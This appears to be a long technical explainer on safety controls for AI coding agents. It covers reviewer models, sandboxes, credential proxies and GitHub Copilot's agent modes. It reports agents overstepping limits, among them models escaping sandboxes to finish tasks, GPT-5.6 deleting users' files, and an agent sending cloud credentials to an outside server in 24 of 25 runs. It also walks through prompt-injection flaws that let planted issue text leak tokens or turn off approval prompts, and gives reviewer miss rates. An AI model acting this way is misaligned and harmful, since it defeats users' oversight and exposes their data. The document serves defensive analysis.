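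Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, which can overwrite the branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Such an approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be enforced.

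### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. A mistaken refusal therefore usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the session. The user can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry, which the reviewer then checks again.

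After actions are blocked three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In March, Anthropic's design ended unattended runs at this limit because no user was there to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but an unattended agent now continues and can propose more actions.

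If the reviewer gives no usable answer, for example because the check on Anthropic's servers timed out, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex began as a component called Guardian. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) dates its addition to the code to 13 March 2026, and OpenAI released it as Auto-review in April. It depends on Codex's sandbox, which enforces a limit on what a command can reach. Actions that the sandbox permits run without review. When the agent needs to go beyond that limit, it sends a request to the reviewer instead of the user.

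| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Most actions other than reads, project edits and those a rule decides | Requests to leave the sandbox, and certain other calls that need approval |
| What it receives | User messages, most tool calls and project notes | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
| Can it look things up? | No, but Claude Code adds some facts, such as the repository's status | Yes, with read-only checks |
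| Repeated refusals | The user gets prompts again after 3 in a row or 20 in total | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Default | On for most interactive sessions | Off; the user approves requests |

The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Auto-review* and OpenAI's other documentation from May 2026. According to Vaughan, Codex also refuses the action on a timeout. But it reports the timeout to the agent separately from a refusal, with a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without this distinction, an agent might mistake a timeout for a refusal and abandon a sound approach.

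The two reviewers also treat user consent differently. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Auto-review can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk action that the user has sufficiently authorized. A low-risk action can therefore pass even if the user never asked for it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

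### Error rates in March 2026

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions  
false-negative rate = harmful actions allowed / all harmful actions

Anthropic measured both when it introduced auto mode:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
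| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned stage makes auto mode usable by reducing how many harmless actions are blocked. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would block about 850, while the two stages together block about 40. But adding the reasoned stage also causes the reviewer to miss more harmful actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

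The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the fast filter, so results could be worse on new cases.

When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be false positives even if the false-positive rate is low. If 10 of 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would stop about eight of them and block 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be needless.

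The number of actions a reviewer blocks is poor evidence that it works. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". But if each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions would include a block even if every action were harmless, so Gusto's refusals could all have been mistakes.

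OpenAI's results look similar but measure something different. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and missed the other 9.7%. When users had approved a real request to leave the sandbox, Auto-review also approved it 99.1% of the time. The 0.9% it denied isn't quite a false-positive rate, because users may have approved some harmful requests without reading them.

### Apollo's test and the production sessions

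Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

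Some of this improvement could come from fixes specific to the attacks Apollo had shared, so a second set that Anthropic never saw provides better evidence. On that set, the revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%, and most of the gain would have carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes made the reviewer block more harmless actions. It also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

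Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting production data appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

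These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with severe harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the severe ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though severe harm was equally common in both modes.

Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for the riskiest work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who switches out of auto mode to check each tool call when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions have more opportunities for severe harm. The grading model could also misjudge what a user had asked for, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode does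 no worse than manual approval in practice, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

Researchers outside the companies have found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests for work such as canceling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request had a clear purpose but left the exact targets or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the harmful actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were project edits, which auto mode exempts from review by design. Among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task and don't think the results contradict each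 other.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. During the tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions about as often as authorized ones, with no statistically significant difference.

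But the reviewers often had no way to know the right answer. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the deciding rule appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. A user might ask for the removal of old test files, for example, without saying that only their own files should go. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as the owner and the part of the system. They then had each reviewer judge the same recorded actions with and without it:

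| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorized actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The Claude Code figures are especially uncertain. They cover only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three rounds of judging the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. Each product also judged its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers.

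A stronger reviewer model didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions that they should have blocked. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to do the second-stage check, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The study also compared reviewers with and without tool results. Across nine models given the same test, adding tool results changed the miss rate from 58% to 62% when the request's scope was unclear. When the request stated its scope, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore has a drawback when the user has given clear limits. But that decision is meant to protect the reviewer from planted instructions, and Yang and colleagues didn't include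 any in the reviewer's input.

Some of Codex's remaining errors come from how it weighs risk against consent. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk.

Stating the scope in the request helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with these clearer requests, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is the best case, because the researchers derived the scope statements from the correct answers. A developer may not know in advance which limits matter, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken limits.

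Another way to help a reviewer is to show it what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a harness that runs the command first, gives the reviewer a report of its effects, and keeps the changes only if the reviewer approves. This could settle doubts that the text of a command leaves open, but undoing a change to a file is much easier than recalling data already sent to another computer.

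### Should a reviewer model replace prompts?

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which is the best argument for replacing approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate reviewer has no task to finish, whereas an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

For someone who would otherwise run an agent without any checks, a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach is a clear improvement. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that Auto-review was usually off when GPT-5.6 deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). This shows that the realistic alternative is often to run the agent without checks, though it doesn't prove that Auto-review would have prevented the deletions.

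The reviewer has to guess what the user meant, and it guesses badly on unclear requests. OpenAI also found in its tests that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. The company doesn't rely on Auto-review to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox.

Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. When the company made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

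Developers can use model review for some actions and human approval for others. An "ask" rule still prompts the user in auto mode, so a team could let the second model review test runs but require a person's approval before the agent publishes code. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

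## Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and processes a command can reach while it runs. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and every process it starts. Permission rules, approval prompts and reviewer models apply earlier and control whether the command may start.

A command such as `pytest` runs whatever code the tests contain. A harness can check the command's name and arguments, but as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out, it can't monitor or control what happens after the command starts another program. If the sandbox makes the user's home folder read-only, a test can't delete it, whether the attempt came from a mistake, overreach or a planted instruction.

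A sandbox doesn't check whether permitted actions are correct, so tests, review and Git are still needed to find and undo damage within the sandbox's limits, such as a wrong format in `dates.py`.

### From file restrictions to virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs send it requests, called system calls, to open files, start processes and use the network. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the kernel a command shares with the rest of the computer (the host).

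| Method | What it does | What the command shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File restrictions | Allow or refuse access by path | The kernel and all permitted files | Little delay, but someone has to list the folders each tool needs |
| Namespaces | Give a process its own view of folders, other processes and the network | The kernel and any folders made visible | Little delay, but tools that need the host's processes or network fail |
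| System-call filter | Refuses chosen requests to the kernel | The kernel, except for the refused requests | Programs that need a refused request fail |
| Container | Combines namespaces with a separate set of system files | The kernel and any shared folders | Building and starting the container |
| gVisor | Answers a container's system calls in a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program | The hardware, any shared folders and, indirectly, the host's kernel | Slower system calls; Linux only |
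| Virtual machine | Runs a complete kernel on simulated hardware | The hardware, any shared folders and the software that runs the machine | Startup time and memory |

Coding agents usually combine the first three methods. On Linux, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex uses a small program called bubblewrap to create separate namespaces for folders, processes and the network, and then a filter called seccomp to block some system calls. If bubblewrap is unavailable, Codex can fall back on Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files without creating namespaces. Vaughan calls this option lighter but less comprehensive. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, which is built into the system.

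All of these methods, like ordinary containers, leave the host's kernel exposed, so a flaw in the kernel could let code inside the sandbox take over the whole computer. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but considers a virtual machine potentially stronger. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents that are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Agents run in them without approval prompts by default. An agent that can edit a shared project folder can still affect programs that later use the folder, so Docker's claim that there is "no path back to the host" is too strong.

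Stronger isolation also causes practical problems. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine, and the event logs Anthropic offers instead do not allow live monitoring.

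### Installing a package in a Linux sandbox

Suppose the agent wants to add a date library to the calendar project and runs `pip install python-dateutil`. The project keeps its packages in its own folder. With Claude Code's sandbox turned on, the installation works as follows:

1. Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read most other files on the computer but not change them.
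2. The command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the developer's network. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to make connections on the command's behalf.
3. `pip` asks the proxy to connect to `pypi.org`. The proxy looks for that name in a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. Claude Code therefore asks the user to approve the domain. In auto mode, the agent names the domains it needs, and the reviewer model judges them together with the command.
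4. The proxy looks up the address of an approved domain. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine or the internal service from which cloud machines obtain credentials.
5. `pip` finds the package and downloads it from `files.pythonhosted.org`, which needs approval too.
6. `pip` installs the package in the project folder. If the package arrives as source code, `pip` may run its build script, which has the same limits as `pip` itself.

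In the sandbox, a malicious build script could not add a command to the user's shell startup file or contact an unlisted server, but it could still change the project. The installed library might also run outside the sandbox later. In *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (July 2026), Fadilpašić reported that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files written inside it.

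Harness makers therefore protect some files even in folders where the agent can write. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, Git's hooks and several other files that programs load automatically. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so the agent has to leave the sandbox to commit its work. NVIDIA considers such protection mandatory for configuration files and argues that an agent should not be able to change them, even with the user's approval.

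The timing of these checks matters too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code processed a project's configuration before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a command in the configuration could run as soon as the user opened the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs this configuration.

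In Codex, the same installation would fail at first, because commands have no network access by default. A developer could approve the command or define a profile for the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes such profiles, which are still in beta and combine file and network rules:

```toml
default_permissions = "calendar"

[permissions.calendar]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.calendar.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
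"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.calendar.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.calendar.network.domains]
"pypi.org" = "allow"
"files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"
```

This profile lets commands edit the project and download packages but not read `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Codex's older settings are easier to get wrong because they have separate switches for network access and the proxy, and a user who turns on only the first gives commands unrestricted network access. OpenAI's setup for its own developers allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

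### Why a sandbox needs both file and network limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. Without network limits, a command could read a private key and send it to an attacker. If only the network is limited, the command could change a startup file or the harness's settings so that another program outside the sandbox makes the connection later. Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation while keeping the network limits, but Anthropic recommends this only when the user trusts that the commands won't widen their own access.

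Even with both limits, data can leave through a domain on the list. Outside researchers reported a flaw to Anthropic in which a malicious file in a user's project led Claude Cowork to upload other project files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their domain was on the list. The proxy now also checks that each request uses the session's own credential.

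Anthropic concluded that an entry on the list permits everything a command can do at that domain, including uploads. This makes broad entries such as `github.com` risky, because anyone can have an account there. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the domain name the command gives it and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. A command may be able to reach an unlisted server as a result, so Anthropic recommends a proxy that inspects this traffic for users who need a stronger guarantee.

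The proxy also blocks some legitimate work. Most database programs ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even if their server is on the list. Docker commands don't work there either. A developer can exclude a command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with the user's full access, even if it executes a script the agent has just edited.

### Keeping credentials outside

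Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most files on the computer by default, including files that contain credentials. Users have to list the files and settings they want to protect.

In a controlled security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. Defenses that look for a conflict with the user's wishes had little to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have worked.

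There are several ways to let an agent use a service without giving it the real credential:

- **A placeholder.** On Linux, Claude Code can show commands a fake token. The proxy replaces it with the real one in requests to chosen domains. This requires the proxy to open encrypted traffic.
- **A Git proxy.** Claude Code's cloud version gives the agent a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is publishing to the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub token.
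- **Removal before the agent starts.** Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent begins work.
- **A short-lived token.** NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials and having a separate service issue temporary ones for the task.

A placeholder prevents theft of the token but not every misuse of it, so the token's permissions also have to be narrow. If PocketOS's cloud token had been behind such a proxy, and Railway's servers had been on the list, the agent could still have asked Railway to delete the production database.

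### How the products compare

Defaults change quickly. The table uses Anthropic's current documentation, OpenAI's from June and July 2026 and Google's from August.

| Harness | Mechanism | Default state | Network access in the sandbox | Are local MCP servers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, its own sandbox on Windows | On | Off; the user can allow all domains or only listed ones | The documented limits apply to commands; MCP calls labeled destructive need approval |
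| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux; none on Windows itself | Off | Only approved domains | No |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt, a Windows sandbox, or containers, with gVisor as an option | The user turns on the sandbox for the whole program | Open in the default macOS profile | Google does not say; servers started inside a fully sandboxed program should inherit its limits |
| OpenHands | A container or remote machine; a local mode has no isolation | Depends on how the user runs it | Normally open in a container | Depends on where the server runs |
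| Pi and other harnesses without a sandbox | None | – | Same as the user's account | No |

Barbaste and colleagues consider Codex's safety design the most complete of the eleven harnesses they examine, because it combines command rules, a reviewer model and sandboxes for three operating systems. The defaults matter as much as the mechanisms. Codex and Claude Code use similar sandboxing technology on Linux, but Codex turns the sandbox on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn it on themselves.

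Gemini CLI also has a separate sandbox for individual actions, such as shell commands and file edits. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains how to turn it off but does not give its default setting. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Gemini CLI can ask the user to grant the missing permission for that run only.

The products also differ in how a command can leave the sandbox. In Codex, the agent requests approval from the user or from Auto-review, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code, the agent may retry a failed command without the sandbox, and a permission rule that allows the command also allows this retry. A developer who allows every Python command may therefore never see a prompt when one runs outside the sandbox. Users can disable the retry.

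Sandboxes often don't cover MCP servers. Claude Code runs local MCP servers, hooks and several other helper programs outside its sandbox, with the user's full access. Permission rules, rather than the sandbox, restrict its file-editing tools. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine closes much of this gap. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also explains how to sandbox a single MCP server. No local sandbox can restrict what a remote MCP server does on its provider's machines.

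### Evidence on prompts, task success and containment

In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Seeing fewer prompts could help developers notice dangerous commands, since testers in an Anthropic study caught fewer of these commands after many prompts.

The 84% figure measures convenience rather than safety, because a sandbox that allowed everything would remove even more prompts. The figure also comes from the product's maker, and users with different projects may need more exceptions.

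An experiment with a different design suggests that agents can interrupt users less often without becoming less successful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review before they become permanent. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less user interaction and matched the baseline success rate. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, it let the agent correct itself in 8 and kept all the effects available for review. These results are good evidence for making file changes reversible, but they don't show how network restrictions affect an agent's work.

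There is less published evidence on how much sandboxes slow agents down. Anthropic describes the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Google says the same of containers after the first build, and NVIDIA says that the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. These claims are plausible and come from companies that know the technology, but none comes with a measurement. Virtual machines would also slow an agent more if it started a new one for every short command than if it kept one running.

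The evidence on containment consists mostly of individual cases. Anthropic reports that established components such as gVisor, seccomp and the software that runs its virtual machines have been dependable, while the proxy it built itself failed in the Cowork case. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, but doesn't say how often or from what kind of sandbox. These cases support using well-tested components and reviewing the custom code around them, but they don't show how often sandboxes stop attacks or accidents.

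### Should a harness include its own sandbox?

The strongest reason to build a sandbox into a coding agent is that many developers will not set one up themselves. The users who reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data were all working without one, and Codex's default limits would have blocked writes to most of the home folder. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, ordinary tools such as package managers and test runners inherit the same limits, so a developer can let an agent run them without reading every command.

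Pi's developers object that a partial sandbox gives users false confidence. This concern is reasonable for Claude Code. Its sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers, but a user who turns it on might assume that it does. By default, if a required component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can configure it to stop instead.

Poor documentation makes the problem worse. In a post about Anthropic's article *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely explain their products thoroughly enough for users to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's article as an exception.

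Pi is right that sandboxing shell commands does not confine the whole agent. But a maker can keep the sandbox and reduce false confidence in it by stating what it doesn't cover and by having the harness block commands when the sandbox can't start.

Isolating the whole program, as Pi recommends, makes more sense for unattended work or unfamiliar code. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends separate environments, such as virtual machines. Developers can also add a sandbox to an existing agent. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares four products for this: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

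An outer boundary, such as a container, needs the same care as a built-in sandbox. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's own credentials. A container with open network access and a production token protects the developer's laptop, but an agent inside it can still reach the production database.

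## How GitHub Copilot's agent modes combine these parts

GitHub Copilot can run an agent in a code editor, in a terminal or on a machine that GitHub provides. The loop is much the same in all three, but the credentials, sandboxes and approvals differ, so the risks of a request depend on where the developer makes it.

### Three places to run the agent

Agent mode in an editor such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code) works directly on the developer's files, and Copilot CLI does the same from a terminal. The cloud agent, which GitHub called the coding agent until spring 2026, works in the background and usually returns a pull request. The table draws on GitHub's *Application card*, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* and VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

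| | Agent mode in VS Code | Cloud agent | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | The developer's machine, or a container or remote machine the developer connects to | A temporary machine that GitHub provides | The developer's machine, or a cloud sandbox |
| Credentials | The developer's own | Access to one repository, plus any secrets that administrators add for agents | The developer's own, when it runs locally |
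| Network access | Open by default, even in the sandbox | A firewall with a list of allowed sites | Open unless the user or company restricts it |
| What needs approval | Actions that no rule, saved approval or built-in decision covers | Workflows (automated jobs) on its pull request, but not individual commands | File changes, access outside the starting folder and commands that may be dangerous |
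| Who reviews the result | The developer, before committing | The requester and, if the repository requires approvals, someone else | The developer, before committing |

Individual subscribers to a paid plan have the cloud agent by default. On Business and Enterprise plans, it is off until an administrator enables it.

GitHub's Application card first states that every action the CLI takes requires explicit permission, but later says that the CLI asks before running commands that "may be dangerous", which implies that some commands run without a prompt. Users can turn the permission prompts off, and GitHub expects most of them to grant full permissions when the CLI works unattended.

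In VS Code, the approval rules depend on the harness, not the model. A Copilot session that uses a Claude model follows Copilot's rules, but VS Code can also run the Claude and Codex harnesses, which have their own rules. Neither can enforce a company's Copilot settings, so where such settings apply, VS Code disables both unless an administrator permits them.

### The date repair in the editor

In VS Code, the repair that issue 42 asks for could go like this:

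1. The developer opens the project and confirms that they trust it. Until then, a feature called Workspace Trust keeps the project in restricted mode, which disables agents and stops the project's own tasks from starting automatically.
2. The developer chooses a permission level and asks Copilot to fix issue 42.
3. Copilot fetches the issue through GitHub's MCP server and adds the text to the context window.
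4. Copilot edits `dates.py`. VS Code saves the change immediately and shows the developer a diff.
5. Copilot proposes running `pytest`. If nothing already allows the command, VS Code asks the developer.
6. The developer checks the diff and the test output, commits the change and opens a pull request.

Trusting a project in step 1 also extends trust to any MCP servers listed in its configuration file, as VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains. These servers can then start without a separate prompt, so trusting an unfamiliar project can mean running its programs. VS Code advises developers to read the commands in the project's tasks, hooks and MCP configuration before trusting it.

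In step 5, the permission level determines who decides. With Manual permissions, the default, the developer answers any prompt. With Assisted permissions, a reviewer model chooses which actions to refer to the developer. "Allow all" skips ordinary prompts, even for destructive commands. A separate mode, Autopilot, keeps the agent working without further messages from the developer but does not change the permission level.

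The developer can approve `pytest` once, for the session or permanently. VS Code's terminal rules can allow a command or require a prompt, but they can't forbid a command. A rule that requires a prompt overrides one that allows the command, whatever their order, so putting rules in the wrong order can't remove a prompt, as it can in OpenCode, where the last matching rule applies. If the agent joins several commands in one line and any of them needs approval, VS Code prompts the developer to approve the whole line.

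Even with Manual permissions, VS Code can approve read-only and sandboxed commands without prompting the user. This approval comes before VS Code checks the user's terminal rules, so a rule that requires a prompt has no effect on those commands.

In June, GitHub released a preview of local sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows (GitHub, 2026). They restrict shell commands and the programs those commands start. In VS Code, users can configure them to cover MCP servers too, but the built-in file tools run outside the sandbox.

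The sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, so a sandboxed command can run without a prompt and send any data it can read to any server. Developers who turn on the sandbox should also restrict its network access, especially because they may see fewer prompts afterwards. They also need to check the settings in each product, because a change in Copilot CLI does not carry over to the Copilot desktop app, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

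Developers who want a wider boundary can open the project in a development container. Copilot then runs its tools in the container instead of directly on the developer's machine. The container's configuration determines what it can reach. GitHub Codespaces offers a similar setup on a cloud virtual machine.

### The same repair through the cloud agent

A developer can also hand issue 42 to the cloud agent and do something else in the meantime:

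1. The developer assigns the issue to Copilot. The agent receives the title, the description and the existing comments, but no comments that people add to the issue later.
2. GitHub starts a temporary environment. This is either a lightweight cloud sandbox or a machine run by GitHub Actions, the service that carries out a repository's workflows.
3. The agent edits `dates.py` and runs `pytest` without asking anyone to approve the commands. GitHub's overview gives a limit of 59 minutes per session.
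4. By default, Copilot checks the new code for vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and unsafe dependencies, and gets a second opinion from Copilot code review.
5. The agent pushes the change to a new branch, opens a pull request and asks the developer for a review.
6. Someone allows the repository's workflows to run, the required reviewers approve the change and a person merges it.

Nobody watches the individual commands, so the protection comes from limits on who can start the agent, what it can reach and what happens to its work.

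Copilot's cloud agent responds only to people with write access to the repository. A stranger can open an issue on a public project but can't assign it to Copilot. The issue's text can still be unsafe, because a maintainer who assigns the issue gives that text to the agent. GitHub filters out hidden characters and, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, hidden comments in the text's formatting code. This filtering doesn't remove visible instructions.

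The agent can change only one repository and push to only one branch. For a new task, the branch's name begins with `copilot/`. If someone asks Copilot to work on an existing pull request, it uses that pull request's branch. It can't push directly to the main branch, so a bad repair of `parse_date` doesn't reach that branch until someone merges it.

By default, a firewall blocks Copilot's cloud agent from most of the internet but allows package registries and other common sources of software. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command involved. The warning could alert a reviewer to a planted instruction or to a legitimate address missing from the list of allowed sites. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to manage the firewall for all of an organization's repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall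 settings for Copilot cloud agent*.

The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover MCP servers or environment setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. It also works only in the GitHub Actions environment, so teams that run sessions in cloud sandboxes need to check the sandboxes' network limits separately.

Copilot's agent runs the tests in its own environment, but GitHub doesn't run the repository's workflows on the agent's code until someone with write access approves. Workflows may have passwords and permissions that the agent lacks, and the agent's code could use them if it ran automatically. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this check off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain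 write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Many teams require a second person to approve each change. If the developer who assigned issue 42 to Copilot could give that approval, one person could both request the code and accept it. At first, GitHub didn't let requesters approve Copilot's pull requests. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* now says that the requester's approval doesn't count toward the required number. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

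### The flaws GitHub found in 2025

In 2025, a GitHub security researcher tested whether text in an issue could make VS Code's agent mode do something harmful without any confirmation from the user. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes several ways in which it could, all of which depended on faults in the harness:

| What failed | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The check for trusted web addresses compared text patterns and could accept an untrusted site | The agent could send the developer's GitHub token to an attacker | The web tool stopped using that list and now asks before it contacts a new address |
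| The built-in browser tool opened outside sites without asking | The same token could leak | The tool now asks before it opens a new address |
| Edits took effect before the developer chose to keep or undo them | Other programs could act on a change before anyone reviewed it | VS Code stopped the agent from editing files outside the project and added confirmation for sensitive files |
| The agent could edit settings files that control which programs start and which actions need approval | An attacker could run commands on the developer's machine | The same limits on edits |

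The researcher found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, could follow the planted text. Newer models resist such text better, but each fix changed ordinary code and didn't rely on that resistance.

Workspace Trust protects a developer who opens an unfamiliar project. It would not have prevented these attacks, because the harmful text arrived in an issue and the developer could have been working on a trusted project.

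The most serious fault, in the settings files, let the agent turn off its own approval prompts and then run commands without asking. Outside researchers, including Johann Rehberger, also reported it, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773. Keeping the agent inside the project folder would not have been enough, because the settings file was in that folder. The agent also had to be made to ask permission before changing the file.

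### Keeping settings out of the agent's reach

An approval prompt is reliable only if the agent can't change the setting that requires it. NVIDIA's advice to keep an agent away from its own configuration files therefore applies to approval settings as well as sandbox limits, the list of MCP servers and hooks that block dangerous commands.

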